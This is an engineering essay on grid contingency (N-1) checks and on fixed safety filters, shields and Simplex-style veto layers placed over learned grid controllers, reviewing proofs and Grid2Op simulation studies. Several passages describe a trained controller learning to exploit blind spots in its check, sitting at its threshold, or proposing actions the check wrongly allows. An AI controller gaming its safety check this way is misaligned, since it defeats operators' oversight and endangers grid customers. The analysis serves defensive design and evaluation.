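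Opening a line can create an outage that the check cannot evaluate. Suppose the controller keeps bus 1 at 200 megawatts but opens line 1-2. Losing line 1-3 could no longer overload line 1-2, but it would cut off bus 1 and leave bus 3 with no supply until bus 2 started producing. The outage factor for this loss has a zero denominator, so a check built on these factors cannot evaluate it and may skip it. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026), which uses the factors to calculate how large a data centre a grid can connect, includes only selected outages that do not split the network. This simplification is workable when the network's layout is fixed, but when a controller can open lines, its actions determine which outages the check skips. The check would have to treat a split as a loss of generation and require enough reserve at bus 2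 to cover it.

### Correcting the flow after a loss

The $6,400 dispatch is preventive, meaning the same generator outputs must be acceptable before and after every listed loss. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026), which presents a trainable method for satisfying hard constraints, formulates N-1 dispatch this way, with one set of outputs shared by all outage scenarios. Corrective security lets operators or automatic schemes change the outputs after a loss, so a line may temporarily carry more than its long-term limit.

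How far the flow on a line can exceed its continuous rating after a contingency depends on how quickly operators can act. In a training example from ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a line can carry 800 megavolt-amperes (a unit that combines real and reactive power) continuously, 900 for four hours and 950 for 15 minutes. If a contingency would push the flow above 900, operators have 15 minutes to bring it down. If their plan takes longer than that, they may have to act before the contingency happens.

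Suppose line 1-2 in the triangle can carry 150 megawatts for 15 minutes. Bus 1 could then produce 150 megawatts if bus 2 can replace 30 of them within 15 minutes of losing line 1-3. The cost falls from $6,400 to $5,500 an hour. If bus 2's generator can add only one megawatt a minute, the operators can shift just 15 megawatts in time, so bus 1 has to stay at or below 135 megawatts and the cost is $5,950 an hour. The controller's proposal of 200 megawatts fails in both cases. It would pass only if line 1-2 could carry 200 megawatts for as long as it takes to shift 80 of them to bus 2.

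Besides adjusting generators, operators can relieve an overload after a contingency by opening another line. Li and Hedman simulated this method, called corrective switching, and found that it greatly reduced the cost of congestion.

A corrective dispatch is secure only if the correction works. *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems* (2026), which covers grids with many solar plants, wind farms and batteries, points out that the usual calculations show only that an acceptable equilibrium exists after the correction. They do not show that the correction will start, that the grid will get through the seconds and minutes in between, or that the new state will last. In 2017, Hajiesmaili and colleagues wrote that most security-constrained dispatch was still preventive, perhaps partly because correction needs more complex sensing, communication and control.

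A preventive check on a learned controller has the advantage of needing to test only the proposed order. A corrective check also has to assume that someone or something will act properly after the loss. If the learned controller is supposed to make the correction, the check depends on the same controller it is meant to restrain.

### The real-time cycle and its rules

The example assumed that the flows and limits were known exactly. In a control room, a program called a state estimator first fits a consistent set of voltages and flows to thousands of measurements, some of which are missing or wrong. Contingency analysis starts from this estimate. In New England, according to Li and Hedman, the analysis gives operators a list of every constraint where the flow after a contingency would exceed 90 percent of the emergency limit. The dispatch program uses this list, which is much shorter than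 the full set of constraints. Operators handle problems that redispatch cannot fix, for example by adjusting transformers or switching capacitors.

In North America, NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires an assessment of the grid's present and potential condition at least every 30 minutes. Operators who find a violation must start a plan to correct it. The standard also sets a maximum time that operators may exceed the most serious limits, those whose violation could lead to instability or a cascade.

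NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in force since April 2024, requires the assessment to cover the loss of any single generator, transmission circuit, transformer, shunt device (such as a capacitor bank) or pole of a direct-current link. After any of these losses, flows must be within emergency ratings. Operators may plan to cut off customers manually only after they have used every other adjustment. They may not count on automatic under-frequency load shedding when they set stability limits, so the emergency relays stay in reserve and operators cannot use them to justify a riskier dispatch.

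The European Union's regulation on operating transmission systems requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. It permits temporary overloads after a loss if operators have prepared a remedy that they can complete in the time the equipment allows. They must also consider the risk that the remedy fails. If a listed contingency would break a limit even after the available remedies, the grid is in an "alert state". Operators do not have to meet the N-1 criterion during switching sequences or while they prepare and carry out remedies. Unless a member state decides otherwise, they are also exempt when the consequences would stay local.

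Both sets of rules allow for temporary insecurity on the grid, and neither requires a contingency analysis before every order. This suits a system in which the dispatch changes every five minutes under human supervision. A controller acting every few seconds could take the grid through many states between assessments. The European exemption for switching also matters because much of the research on learned control is about switching. A veto layer would therefore have to check each action, including the intermediate steps of a switching sequence.

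Computing time limits how thorough such a check can be. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the Texas operator's security-constrained optimisation takes so much computation that staff have to limit the scope of real-time studies, and suggests that machine learning could speed it up. Checking one proposed dispatch is much easier than finding the best one, because the program only has to evaluate the inequalities. A fast learned optimiser followed by a slower, exact check is therefore a plausible combination, provided the check still covers the whole contingency list.

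### What contingency analysis leaves out

N-1 security covers only the events on the list. European rules distinguish three types of contingency. "Ordinary" contingencies affect a single element, "exceptional" ones affect several elements through a common cause, and "out-of-range" ones include simultaneous failures without a common cause. Operators have to list an exceptional contingency when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely, or when its impact would be high. They do not have to prepare for every combination, and could not do so in real time. California's 2,200 contingencies form about 2.4 million pairs, and simulating them all at the speed of its existing analysis would take nearly four days.

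Even with the secure dispatch in the triangle, line 2-3 carries all the power to bus 3 after line 1-3 trips, and losing it as well would black out every customer there. Operators have time to prepare for this second loss only if it does not follow immediately.

The required list also assumes that protection works. NERC's minimum contingencies are faults with "normal clearing", in which the relays and breakers operate as designed, and equipment losses without a fault. A stuck breaker or a relay that trips a healthy line can remove several pieces of equipment at once, and the check covers this only if an operator has added it to the list. N-1 limits and relays are therefore not independent layers of safety, because the limit calculation assumes that relays operate correctly.

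The N-1 inequalities also compare steady states and leave out the seconds between them, when generators may swing out of step or the frequency may fall too far. Operators usually study these dynamics separately and convert the results into flow limits. European rules require a stability assessment at least once a year. If ordinary limits are reached before the stability limits, operators may rely on offline studies from longer-term planning. NERC also accepts limits calculated in advance. But engineers calculate them for the generation patterns they expect. A learned controller might find a cheap pattern that nobody has studied, and a check based on the old stability limits could pass it.

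Most real-time dispatch programs also simplify the physics. They usually use "DC power flow", a linear approximation that leaves out reactive power and treats voltages as constant. A presentation published by FERC (2020) describes it as a compromise between accuracy and speed. Suppose line 1-2 has a true limit of 120 megavolt-amperes and, after line 1-3 trips, must carry 50 megavolt-amperes of reactive power as well as 120 megawatts. The total is √(120² + 50²), or 130 megavolt-amperes, so the dispatch that passed the linear check overloads the line by 8 percent. Full contingency analysis can catch such errors, and California's version reports voltage violations as well as overloads. A grid can still pass its N-1 calculations and then lose control of its voltage, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

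All of these calculations depend on their inputs. If a database lists line 1-2's limit as 200 megawatts instead of 120, the check will pass the controller's original proposal. A controller that reads the same database would use the same wrong limit. ERCOT found that wrong input data for the dispatch program caused most pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some could go undetected for more than six months. Its rule-based method of finding them was slow and error-prone. N-1 constraints enter the same program, although a pricing anomaly is not a security violation.

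The check can also stop working. In 2003, a regional operator's state estimator failed for much of the afternoon before the blackout. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-Time Assessments* now gives guidance on completing the 30-minute assessment without contingency analysis, or even without the whole energy management system. Under the European rules, losing such tools for more than half an hour puts the grid in an emergency state, even if every line is within its limits. Under a similar rule, a learned controller would lose its authority whenever the check was unavailable, so operators would still need to be able to run the grid without the controller.

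### The cost of security

Hajiesmaili and colleagues define the "price of security" as the cost of the secure dispatch divided by the cost of the cheapest dispatch without N-1 constraints. This ratio is 1.6 in the triangle, but it depends heavily on demand. If customers at bus 3 needed only 120 megawatts, bus 1 could supply them all securely and the ratio would be 1. At 160 megawatts it would be 1.375.

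For two buses joined by two lines, Hajiesmaili and colleagues derived the exact worst-case ratio of dispatch cost with N-1 limits to cost without them. The ratio is highest when all the demand is at the expensive bus and just fills the lines from the cheap one. At lower demand the lines have spare capacity, and at higher demand the expensive generator has to run even without N-1 limits, so the limits add proportionately less to the cost. With two equal lines and one generator twice as expensive as the other, the worst-case ratio is 1.5. In their experiments on a modified five-bus test grid, the highest ratio was 1.47, and it rose to 1.75 as they simplified the network.

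These are worst cases on tiny grids, so they are weak evidence of how much security constraints add to a real system's yearly operating costs. Hajiesmaili and colleagues knew of no earlier analysis of these added costs. Operators publish congestion costs, but those include the cost of limits that would bind even without any contingency.

*Long-Term Benefits of Network Boosters for Renewables Integration and Corrective Grid Security* (2021) used a planning model to study network boosters, fast-acting devices that relieve the remaining lines after one fails. In the model, moving from preventive to corrective security saved €2.4 billion a year. Allowing a mix of the two saved only 0.25 percent more than a largely corrective approach. With a weak climate target, the lines were less heavily loaded, and the model's plan included no boosters. The savings therefore depend on how heavily the grid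 is loaded and on the devices working when a line fails.

N-1 security treats every contingency on the list alike, regardless of its probability or cost. Researchers have proposed probabilistic alternatives since the 1970s. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel, 2016) reported that grid operators and regulators had accepted none of them. It attributed this to poor data, heavy computation, disputes over who should bear the costs, and the difficulty of measuring what society would gain.

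Their proposal minimises the expected cost of generation and outages while limiting the probability of a very severe outage. They tested it on a triangular network with three generators, 100 megawatts of demand and a limit of 55 megawatts on each line. The standard approach, which assumed that corrections after a loss always work, chose a dispatch costing €2,325 for the hour. But if one line failed and the correction did not work, the other two would overload and trip, and customers using 87.5 megawatts would lose power. A dispatch costing €2,650 avoided any blackout after a line loss, even if the correction failed.

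Karangelos and colleagues assumed that corrections fail one time in five. Even so, the expected cost of outages under the cheaper dispatch was only €14.7, because line and generator failures are rare. They reported €9.3 for the safer dispatch, but the probabilities and losses in their tables give about €17. The safer dispatch removes the worst blackouts but makes smaller ones more likely, because it relies more on a generator that fails twice as often as the others. With either figure, the cheaper dispatch has the lower total expected cost. The method chose the safer one only because of its limit on the probability of a severe outage, which was 1 in 100,000. With a limit of 1 in 100, it chose the cheaper one.

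A probabilistic check could direct spending to where it reduces risk most and make the trade-off between cost and risk explicit. But it would need estimates of how often each line fails, how often corrections fail and what a blackout costs, and Karangelos and colleagues set their outage costs arbitrarily. If those estimates were wrong, a veto layer could pass a dangerous order for reasons that are hard to see. N-1 security is cruder and probably too expensive in some hours, but an engineer can verify the result from the contingency list, the network model and the limits.

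## What can be proved about a fixed check on a learned controller

An N-1 check tests one proposed dispatch at a time, but a learned controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects which actions will be possible later. Control theorists have worked out when a fixed check can keep a system within its limits indefinitely, whatever the controller proposes. Their proofs require a good deal of information about the system being controlled, but none about the controller's training or internal workings.

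### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose an isolated grid has a steady demand of 50 megawatts, a battery and a slow generator. Once an hour, the controller can raise the generator's output by 10 megawatts, lower it by 10 or leave it unchanged. The battery supplies the rest of the demand, and the only rule is that the battery must not run out.

The generator is producing 10 megawatts and the battery holds 40 megawatt-hours. If the controller raises the output to 20 megawatts, the battery supplies 30 megawatt-hours over the next hour and has 10 left. If it holds the output at 10, the battery supplies 40 and ends the hour empty. Neither action breaks the rule, so a check that looks one hour ahead would allow both, but either one makes a blackout unavoidable in the following hour. If the generator is at 20 megawatts, it can reach only 30, and the battery would have to supply 20 megawatt-hours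 when it holds 10. If the generator is at 10, it can reach only 20, and the battery is already empty.

The mistake happened earlier. Even if the generator ramps up from 10 megawatts as fast as it can, the battery has to supply 30, 20 and then 10 megawatt-hours in successive hours before the generator covers all the demand, so it needs at least 60 megawatt-hours at the start. The minimum falls to 30 megawatt-hours when the generator is at 20 megawatts, 10 when it is at 30, and none when it is at 40 or more. Suppose the battery held 80 megawatt-hours an hour before, and the controller left the generator at 10 megawatts. A check that enforced these minimums would have blocked that choice, because it left only 40 megawatt-hours in the battery when 60 were necessary. Raising the output to 20 megawatts would have left 50 megawatt-hours, above the minimum of 30.

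Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. Their check forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though there is still room for the next second's water.

### The condition for lasting safety

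Let x be the state of the system, u the controller's action and d a disturbance, such as a change in demand. The next state is f(x, u, d). Let X be the set of states within the limits, U the set of available actions and D the set of disturbances that the designers have allowed for. A set S of states inside X is "robustly controlled-invariant" if:

for every x in S, there is some u in U such that f(x, u, d) is in S for every d in D.

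In the battery example, S contains the states in which the charge is at or above the minimum for the generator's present output. A single action has to work for every disturbance in D, because the controller can't predict which one will occur. If demand could be anywhere between 50 and 60 megawatts, the minimum charge at 10 megawatts of output would rise from 60 to 100 megawatt-hours, and the state with 80 megawatt-hours would be outside S.

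The check allows only actions from the set

Ω(x) = {u in U : f(x, u, d) is in S for every d in D}.

If the system starts in S, Ω(x) contains at least one action. Any action in Ω(x) leads to another state in S, which also has at least one such action, and so on indefinitely. This argument does not depend on the controller. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) proves a general version that holds "for all possible task policies", which would include one that always proposed the most dangerous action it could find.

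A useful S is hard to find. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, but nobody would buy it. The larger S is, the less often the check has to interfere. Dynamic programming can compute the largest possible S, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables and is practical only up to about six. A transmission grid has thousands, so designers use smaller sets with simple shapes, approximate the largest set, or check each action by simulation as the controller proposes it.

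### Four ways to build the check

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. A monitor gives control to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a predefined roll and pull. That maneuver is useless for flying a mission, but the backup only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. On a grid, the backup could be the existing security-constrained dispatch.

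In traditional Simplex, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after it proposes something unsafe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the requirement to verify the backup in advance with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

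Shielding applies the same idea to systems with a finite number of states. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". They also write an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm combines the two into a game between the controller and the environment, then finds every state from which the controller can follow the rule forever. For the water tank, the game has 602 states. The shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

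Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the rule and blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the abstraction. The proof holds only if the environment matches the abstraction, because the algorithm counts the game as won by the shield when the environment does something the abstraction rules out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls shielding a "widely studied theoretical approach" and offers software to make it easier to use, although researchers tested shields on Grid2Op, a grid simulator, the same year.

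A safety filter usually works with continuous quantities and changes the proposed action as little as possible. If the controller proposes v, the filter carries out the action u in Ω(x) that minimises ‖u − v‖². When Ω(x) is too hard to compute, a predictive filter can simulate the proposed action followed by a fallback policy. It allows the action if the fallback would bring the system to a state already known to be safe. Otherwise, it uses the fallback, which passed the same test one step earlier.

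Control barrier functions make the filter intervene gradually. A barrier function h(x) is zero on the edge of S and positive inside it, and the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

for some positive constant α. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts, h is the unused capacity and α is 0.1 per second. At 80 megawatts, the filter lets the flow rise by at most 2 megawatts a second, and at 95 by at most half a megawatt. The flow can approach the limit but not cross it, as long as some available action always satisfies the inequality. Finding a function for which that is true is often hard.

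A filter that switches to a fallback at the edge of S can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues simulated this in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* with a pendulum balanced upright. Their switching filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but the motor's torque jumped repeatedly and the safe set covered only a small part of the permitted states. On a grid, chattering in a controller that switches lines would open and close breakers repeatedly.

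### A frequency controller that can choose only safe actions

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) applied an invariant set to a grid. Their controller adjusts the output of batteries, wind turbines and similar devices to limit disturbances in the seconds before dispatch can respond. Conventional generators respond to frequency with a fixed, roughly linear rule, but devices connected through power electronics can respond in almost any way, so a neural network might find a cheaper rule for them.

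They described the grid with a linear model,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ed(t),

where x contains the angle and frequency deviation of each generator's rotor, u the output of the controllable devices and d the changes in load and uncontrolled renewable power. The matrices A, B and E come from the properties of the generators and lines. The disturbance d can take any value within a bounded set, whose size they estimated from the capacity of the uncontrolled equipment.

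Before training, an optimisation program computes a set S, bounded by linear inequalities, together with a linear rule u = Kx that keeps the system in S under every allowed disturbance. The program chooses both to make S as large as possible. The linear rule is already a safe controller, but it is expensive because it was not chosen for its operating cost. At any state x in S, many other actions are usually safe too. Since the model is linear, the safe actions form a set Ω(x) that is also bounded by linear inequalities and changes at every step.

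The neural network never proposes an unsafe action that a filter then has to correct. Its outputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and a formula called the gauge map converts them into an action in Ω(x). Suppose there is one battery, the safe outputs range from −2 to 6 megawatts, and the linear rule would choose 1. A network output of 0.5 means going halfway from 1 to the upper edge, so the battery produces 3.5 megawatts. An output of −0.5 means going halfway to the lower edge, which gives −0.5 megawatts. With several devices, the gauge map does the same along a straight line from the linear rule's action to the edge of Ω(x):

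u = Kx + (‖v‖ / γ(v)) × v

Here v is the network's output, ‖v‖ is the size of its largest component, and γ(v) is the factor by which Ω(x), measured from Kx, must be scaled for its edge to pass through v. When v is zero, the controller uses Kx.

Tabas and Zhang proved that every policy of this form is safe and that a suitable network can approximate any safe policy for the chosen S. The formula takes little computation, whereas a smallest-change filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step. The formula is also differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how changing the network would affect the final action.

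The test used a simulated grid with nine buses, three generators, three controllable devices and three varying loads. The controller acted every 0.05 seconds and had to keep the angle deviations within 0.1 radians. Training took 200 episodes of 100 steps each, or about 17 minutes of simulated operation. In tests with random disturbances, the trained controller had a lower cumulative cost than the linear rule. An ordinary network trained with a penalty for exceeding the limits broke the angle limit early in training, stayed within it later in training, and then broke it again in testing. The controller with the gauge map stayed within the limit throughout.

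The comparison with the penalty is the more informative result because it shows that a clean record in training can be misleading, even on a very small grid. The lack of violations with the gauge map mostly confirms the proof, since the equations given for the test grid are the linear ones used to compute S. Real grids are nonlinear. The method can treat the difference as an extra disturbance, but this makes S smaller.

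A change in the network is a bigger problem, because when a relay trips a line, the matrix A changes and the old S no longer guarantees anything. Tabas and Zhang left such changes to future work. To cover N-1 contingencies, engineers would need a set for each listed outage, and the controller would have to keep the grid in a state that belonged to all of them, so that it would still be in a valid set after any one loss. The intersection might be much smaller than the original S, or empty. The study also did not check line flows after a loss, so it complements an N-1 check but could not replace one.

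### What relays and N-1 limits satisfy

All these guarantees depend on a correct model, a bound on disturbances, accurate measurements and an available fallback action. These assumptions hold only partly for relays and N-1 limits.

A relay needs a grid model only when engineers choose its settings, while N-1 limits depend on a simplified model at every dispatch. An accurate model can also become wrong when equipment fails, which is when grid protection has to work. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change a system's dynamics so much that a Simplex design for the healthy system no longer works.

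For N-1 limits, the set D is the contingency list, which is finite and explicit, but real disturbances can fall outside it. Setting a bound is difficult even in a laboratory. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how far a small drone departed from their model. The largest error was 0.1267, but there were many outliers, so they set the filter's bound at 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The larger figure would have made the filter more restrictive, but with the smaller one the proof did not cover some of the errors they had already observed.

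Accurate measurement matters most near the edge of S. Suppose the battery gauge in the earlier example reads 60 megawatt-hours when the true charge is 50. With the generator at 10 megawatts, the check would classify the state as safe and order the fastest possible increase, but the battery would still run out 10 megawatt-hours short. Relays depend on their own sensors, and N-1 limits depend on the state estimate. A check can allow for measurement error by requiring an action to be safe in every state consistent with the readings, but it will then block more actions.

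A filter with accurate information can still fail to prevent unsafe behavior. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter on policies that control robots from images and instructions. With an exact simulator to predict the results of each action, the filter improved safety in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but in one of them the share of safe episodes rose only from 40.4 to 63.4 percent. The filter also made a few episodes unsafe that would have been safe without it.

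The grid precedent differs most from the theory in its fallback. A relay can nearly always order a trip, and backup schemes cover a stuck breaker. The trip protects the faulty equipment, but it may push power onto other lines and leave the rest of the grid outside any safe set. In terms of the condition above, the relay has an available action, but nothing guarantees that the next state is in S.

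N-1 security is a one-step check on the grid's response to a loss. It requires the grid to be within emergency limits after any listed contingency, but not to be N-1 secure again. Operators then have to restore security, but meeting the basic rule does not prove that the generators can reach a secure dispatch. A true invariant set would also have to account for the recovery, including the generators' ramping limits and a possible second loss before security is restored. The grid therefore provides a long record of using fixed rules, but not an example of the full mathematical guarantee.

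When no action satisfies every constraint, a safety filter can allow a violation and try to keep it small. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) takes this approach for robots with momentum, which can reach states where no available acceleration meets all the constraints. The approach is sensible, and it resembles a rule that lets a controller improve an insecure dispatch without fully correcting it, but the filter no longer guarantees that every constraint will be met.

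### Training with the check in place

A learned controller can train with the check switched on, so that unsafe actions never reach the system. The training algorithm then treats the check as part of the environment. When the check converts several unsafe proposals into the same safe action, they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Unless the designers add a penalty for unsafe proposals, the reward does not teach the controller that those proposals were unsafe.

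Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated drone following a figure-eight, with a maximum score of 250. They trained controllers with a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. With a penalty weight of 1, the average score was 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With a weight of 10, it was 211 in both cases. Controllers trained without the filter scored 200 with it and 222 without it. Every controller sometimes broke the limits when flying without the filter, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

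Gadipudi and colleagues found a more severe dependence. They trained three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a filter prevented collisions. When they removed the filter, robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98.3 percent of episodes. Action aliasing contributed, and so did the training data, which contained no near-collisions because the filter had prevented them. They then trained the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. This eliminated collisions in the same test, but with 16 robots and two obstacles, 7 percent of episodes still had a collision.

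A grid controller's record with the check switched on is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if the check failed, which is another reason to suspend the controller whenever the check is unavailable. Training with penalties instead of the check would not solve the problem, because penalties don't guarantee safety either.

There are still good reasons to train with the check. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that doing so need not reduce performance in the long run. The best policy trained with a safety filter performs as well as the best safe policy if the filter blocks only actions that leave the largest safe set and the same filter stays on after training. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, a filter with a valid guarantee allowed no violations in training, while one based on a neural network's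 estimate of safety allowed some. The guarantee was possible because the car could always stop and was known to be safe once stopped. A grid has no equivalent of stopping, because even holding the dispatch fixed can be unsafe.

Training with the filter can also teach a controller to avoid corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that don't trigger it unnecessarily. In *FAITH* (2026), policies that had not trained through their filter earned lower rewards and were slightly less safe. But that filter was learned, and the suggested explanation is that more unsafe proposals made it harder to train, which would not be a problem for a fixed check.

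A controller that rarely triggers the check may still operate right at its threshold. If fuel is expensive, the cheapest policy in the battery example is to delay raising the generator's output until the charge has fallen to the minimum of 60 megawatt-hours. That is safe only if the gauge, the demand forecast and the generator's ramp rate are all correct. Raising output at 80 megawatt-hours would leave a margin of 20. *Safe and efficient control using neural networks* (Zhang, 2022) notes that smallest-change filters can make a controller explore the boundary too much, because they move every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set. The gauge map makes it easier to explore the interior, but a controller will still learn to go to the edge if rewards are highest there.

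Ordinary dispatch also runs at its limits, as in the three-bus example, but a trained controller may learn where the check is wrong. Suppose the simulator models reactive power but the check does not, and the reward depends only on cost and on avoiding blocked actions. The controller could learn to favour cheap dispatches that cause line overloads the check cannot detect. An optimiser that uses the same simplified limits might choose such a dispatch by accident, but it gets no feedback that would let it learn the pattern. Designers can reduce this risk by penalising real violations in the simulator as well as blocked actions, and by building a margin for error into the check.

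### Does the controller's quality still matter?

Within its assumptions, the proof guarantees safety for every controller, including a bad one. In Tabas and Zhang's experiment, the controller respected the angle limit from the first episode, when the network's parameters were still random. This is a strong argument for a veto layer, because engineers could verify the check once and then retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, as long as the grid and its limits stayed the same.

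The controller's quality matters again if the check can make mistakes. If the check misses one unsafe action in 10,000, a controller that proposes an unsafe action once a year would get one past the check about every 10,000 years. A controller that proposes one every hour would do so about every 14 months. These intervals assume that the misses are random. They could be much shorter if the controller has learned to propose actions that the check wrongly allows.

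The guarantee also covers only the limits that the designers wrote down. A controller could keep every frequency and angle within bounds while wearing out batteries or running expensive generators for no reason. It could also trigger the fallback of load shedding every week, which would harm customers but still satisfy a rule that covers only frequency. Operators would therefore need to track how often the check intervenes and the harm or expense each fallback causes, as well as whether the grid stays within its limits.

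## Simulator experiments with checked controllers

A transmission grid is usually too large for the proofs described above, so researchers test checked controllers in simulation. A simulated blackout harms no one, and the software can count how often the check intervenes. Many of these experiments use Grid2Op, open-source software from RTE, the French transmission operator.

### Grid2Op and its competitions

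Grid2Op simulates a grid in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives the flow on every line, the output of every generator, the demand at each substation and how the equipment is connected. It does not know future demand or when a line will fail. It can open or close lines, change the output of generators and batteries, or move equipment between the busbars of a substation, which changes the paths power can take. By default, it can change the status of one line and the layout of one substation per step.

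According to its documentation, Grid2Op takes the chosen action, loads the next values of demand and generation, checks that the generators can reach their new outputs, and solves the power-flow equations. It then applies a crude substitute for protection relays. Under the defaults in *Parameters*, a line trips after more than two consecutive steps above its thermal limit, or immediately if the flow passes a higher threshold, such as twice the limit. Each trip moves power onto other lines, so the software solves the equations again and repeats the test until no more lines trip. The episode ends early if the generators cannot reach their outputs, the equations have no solution, or customers lose their supply.

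RTE and its partners used this software to run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The 2019 grid had 20 lines and the 2020 grid had 59 (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, 2022). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reviews the larger of the two 2020 contests, which attracted more than 300 participants. In its "robustness" track, a programmed opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the "adaptability" track, controllers faced mixes of renewable and conventional generation that they had not trained on. Each track had 24 week-long test scenarios of 2,016 steps each. A controller scored 0 for lasting as long as one that did nothing, 80 for completing the week and up to 20 more points for also reducing operating costs, though no participant earned any of those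 20.

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. The team trained a neural network with a few million parameters, partly using an evolutionary algorithm. The top ten entries in each track all simulated candidate actions before carrying one out. Typically, the network ranked up to 1,000 actions, chosen from more than 70,000, and the simulator tested the highest-ranked ones. The entries also contained hand-written rules, such as doing nothing when no line was near its limit and reconnecting lines as soon as the software allowed.

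These rules could do well without any learning. The runner-up in the adaptability track scored 49.32 with a program that simulated 200 switching actions from an ordered list. A similar program came fifth in the robustness track with 41.38, almost 18 points behind Baidu. Marot and colleagues attributed the best teams' advantage partly to planning sequences of actions, which a program that tests one action at a time cannot do. Simulating actions first did not prevent all blackouts. Nine of the 24 robustness scenarios remained unfinished, mostly in winter, when demand was high.

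### A veto layer under forced outages

The competition entries used simulation mainly to choose between actions. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a separate, fixed program that could veto a neural network's actions. The network, trained on a grid with 14 substations, proposed an action, and the program simulated its effect one step ahead. If the program predicted that any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit, it replaced the action with "do nothing". Apart from doing nothing, the network could only disconnect one line at a time.

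Malik compared a "flat" policy, which chooses grid actions directly, with a "hierarchical" one, which chooses a broader switching goal for a lower layer to carry out. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or 16 hours and 40 minutes. The small-grid tests covered 30 episodes in normal conditions and 20 with a forced line outage. Peak loading in the table is the highest loading any line reached during an episode, as a multiple of that line's limit, averaged over episodes.

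| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Flat, unchecked | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Small grid, normal | Flat, checked | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| Small grid, normal | Random actions, checked | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Small grid, outage | Flat, unchecked | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, outage | Flat, checked | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
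| Small grid, outage | Hierarchical, checked | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat, unchecked | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Check alone | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, unchecked | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, checked | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In a further outage test, Malik replaced the simple veto with a filter in the style of a control barrier function. The hierarchical controller again lasted 200 steps, with a peak loading of 0.83 and no vetoes. On another grid that it had not trained on, it lasted 190.2 steps on average, with a peak loading of 0.84 and 0.1 vetoes per episode.

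The check roughly tripled the flat policy's survival after an outage. Malik also describes the safety limits as hard constraints that hold regardless of the policy's quality, but they did not hold in this test. With the check running, peak loading still averaged 14 percent above the limit, and some episodes ended in failure.

The overloads are more likely to have happened because the check covers only one step ahead than because of the outages alone. Disconnecting a line may be harmless at night but leave too little capacity for the morning, and Malik's list of actions has no way to reconnect it. Malik used fixed random seeds to give each controller the same conditions, and the hierarchical controller's peak averaged only 0.85, so most outages probably left every line within its limit at first.

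Like a strict N-1 check, Malik's check can block improvements. If an outage left a line at 120 percent of its limit, the check would reject a switching action that cut the loading to 105 percent. Grid2Op would soon trip the line if the controller kept doing nothing.

The hierarchical controller's result provides little evidence about the check. The check intervened once in every 800 steps, so the policy itself must have produced nearly all of the good performance. Malik did not run the hierarchical controller without the check in the outage test, so the check's contribution there is unknown. Malik also did not test a controller that always did nothing. This omission is serious when the only alternative to doing nothing is disconnecting lines, because a policy could get a low veto count and a long survival time by hardly ever acting.

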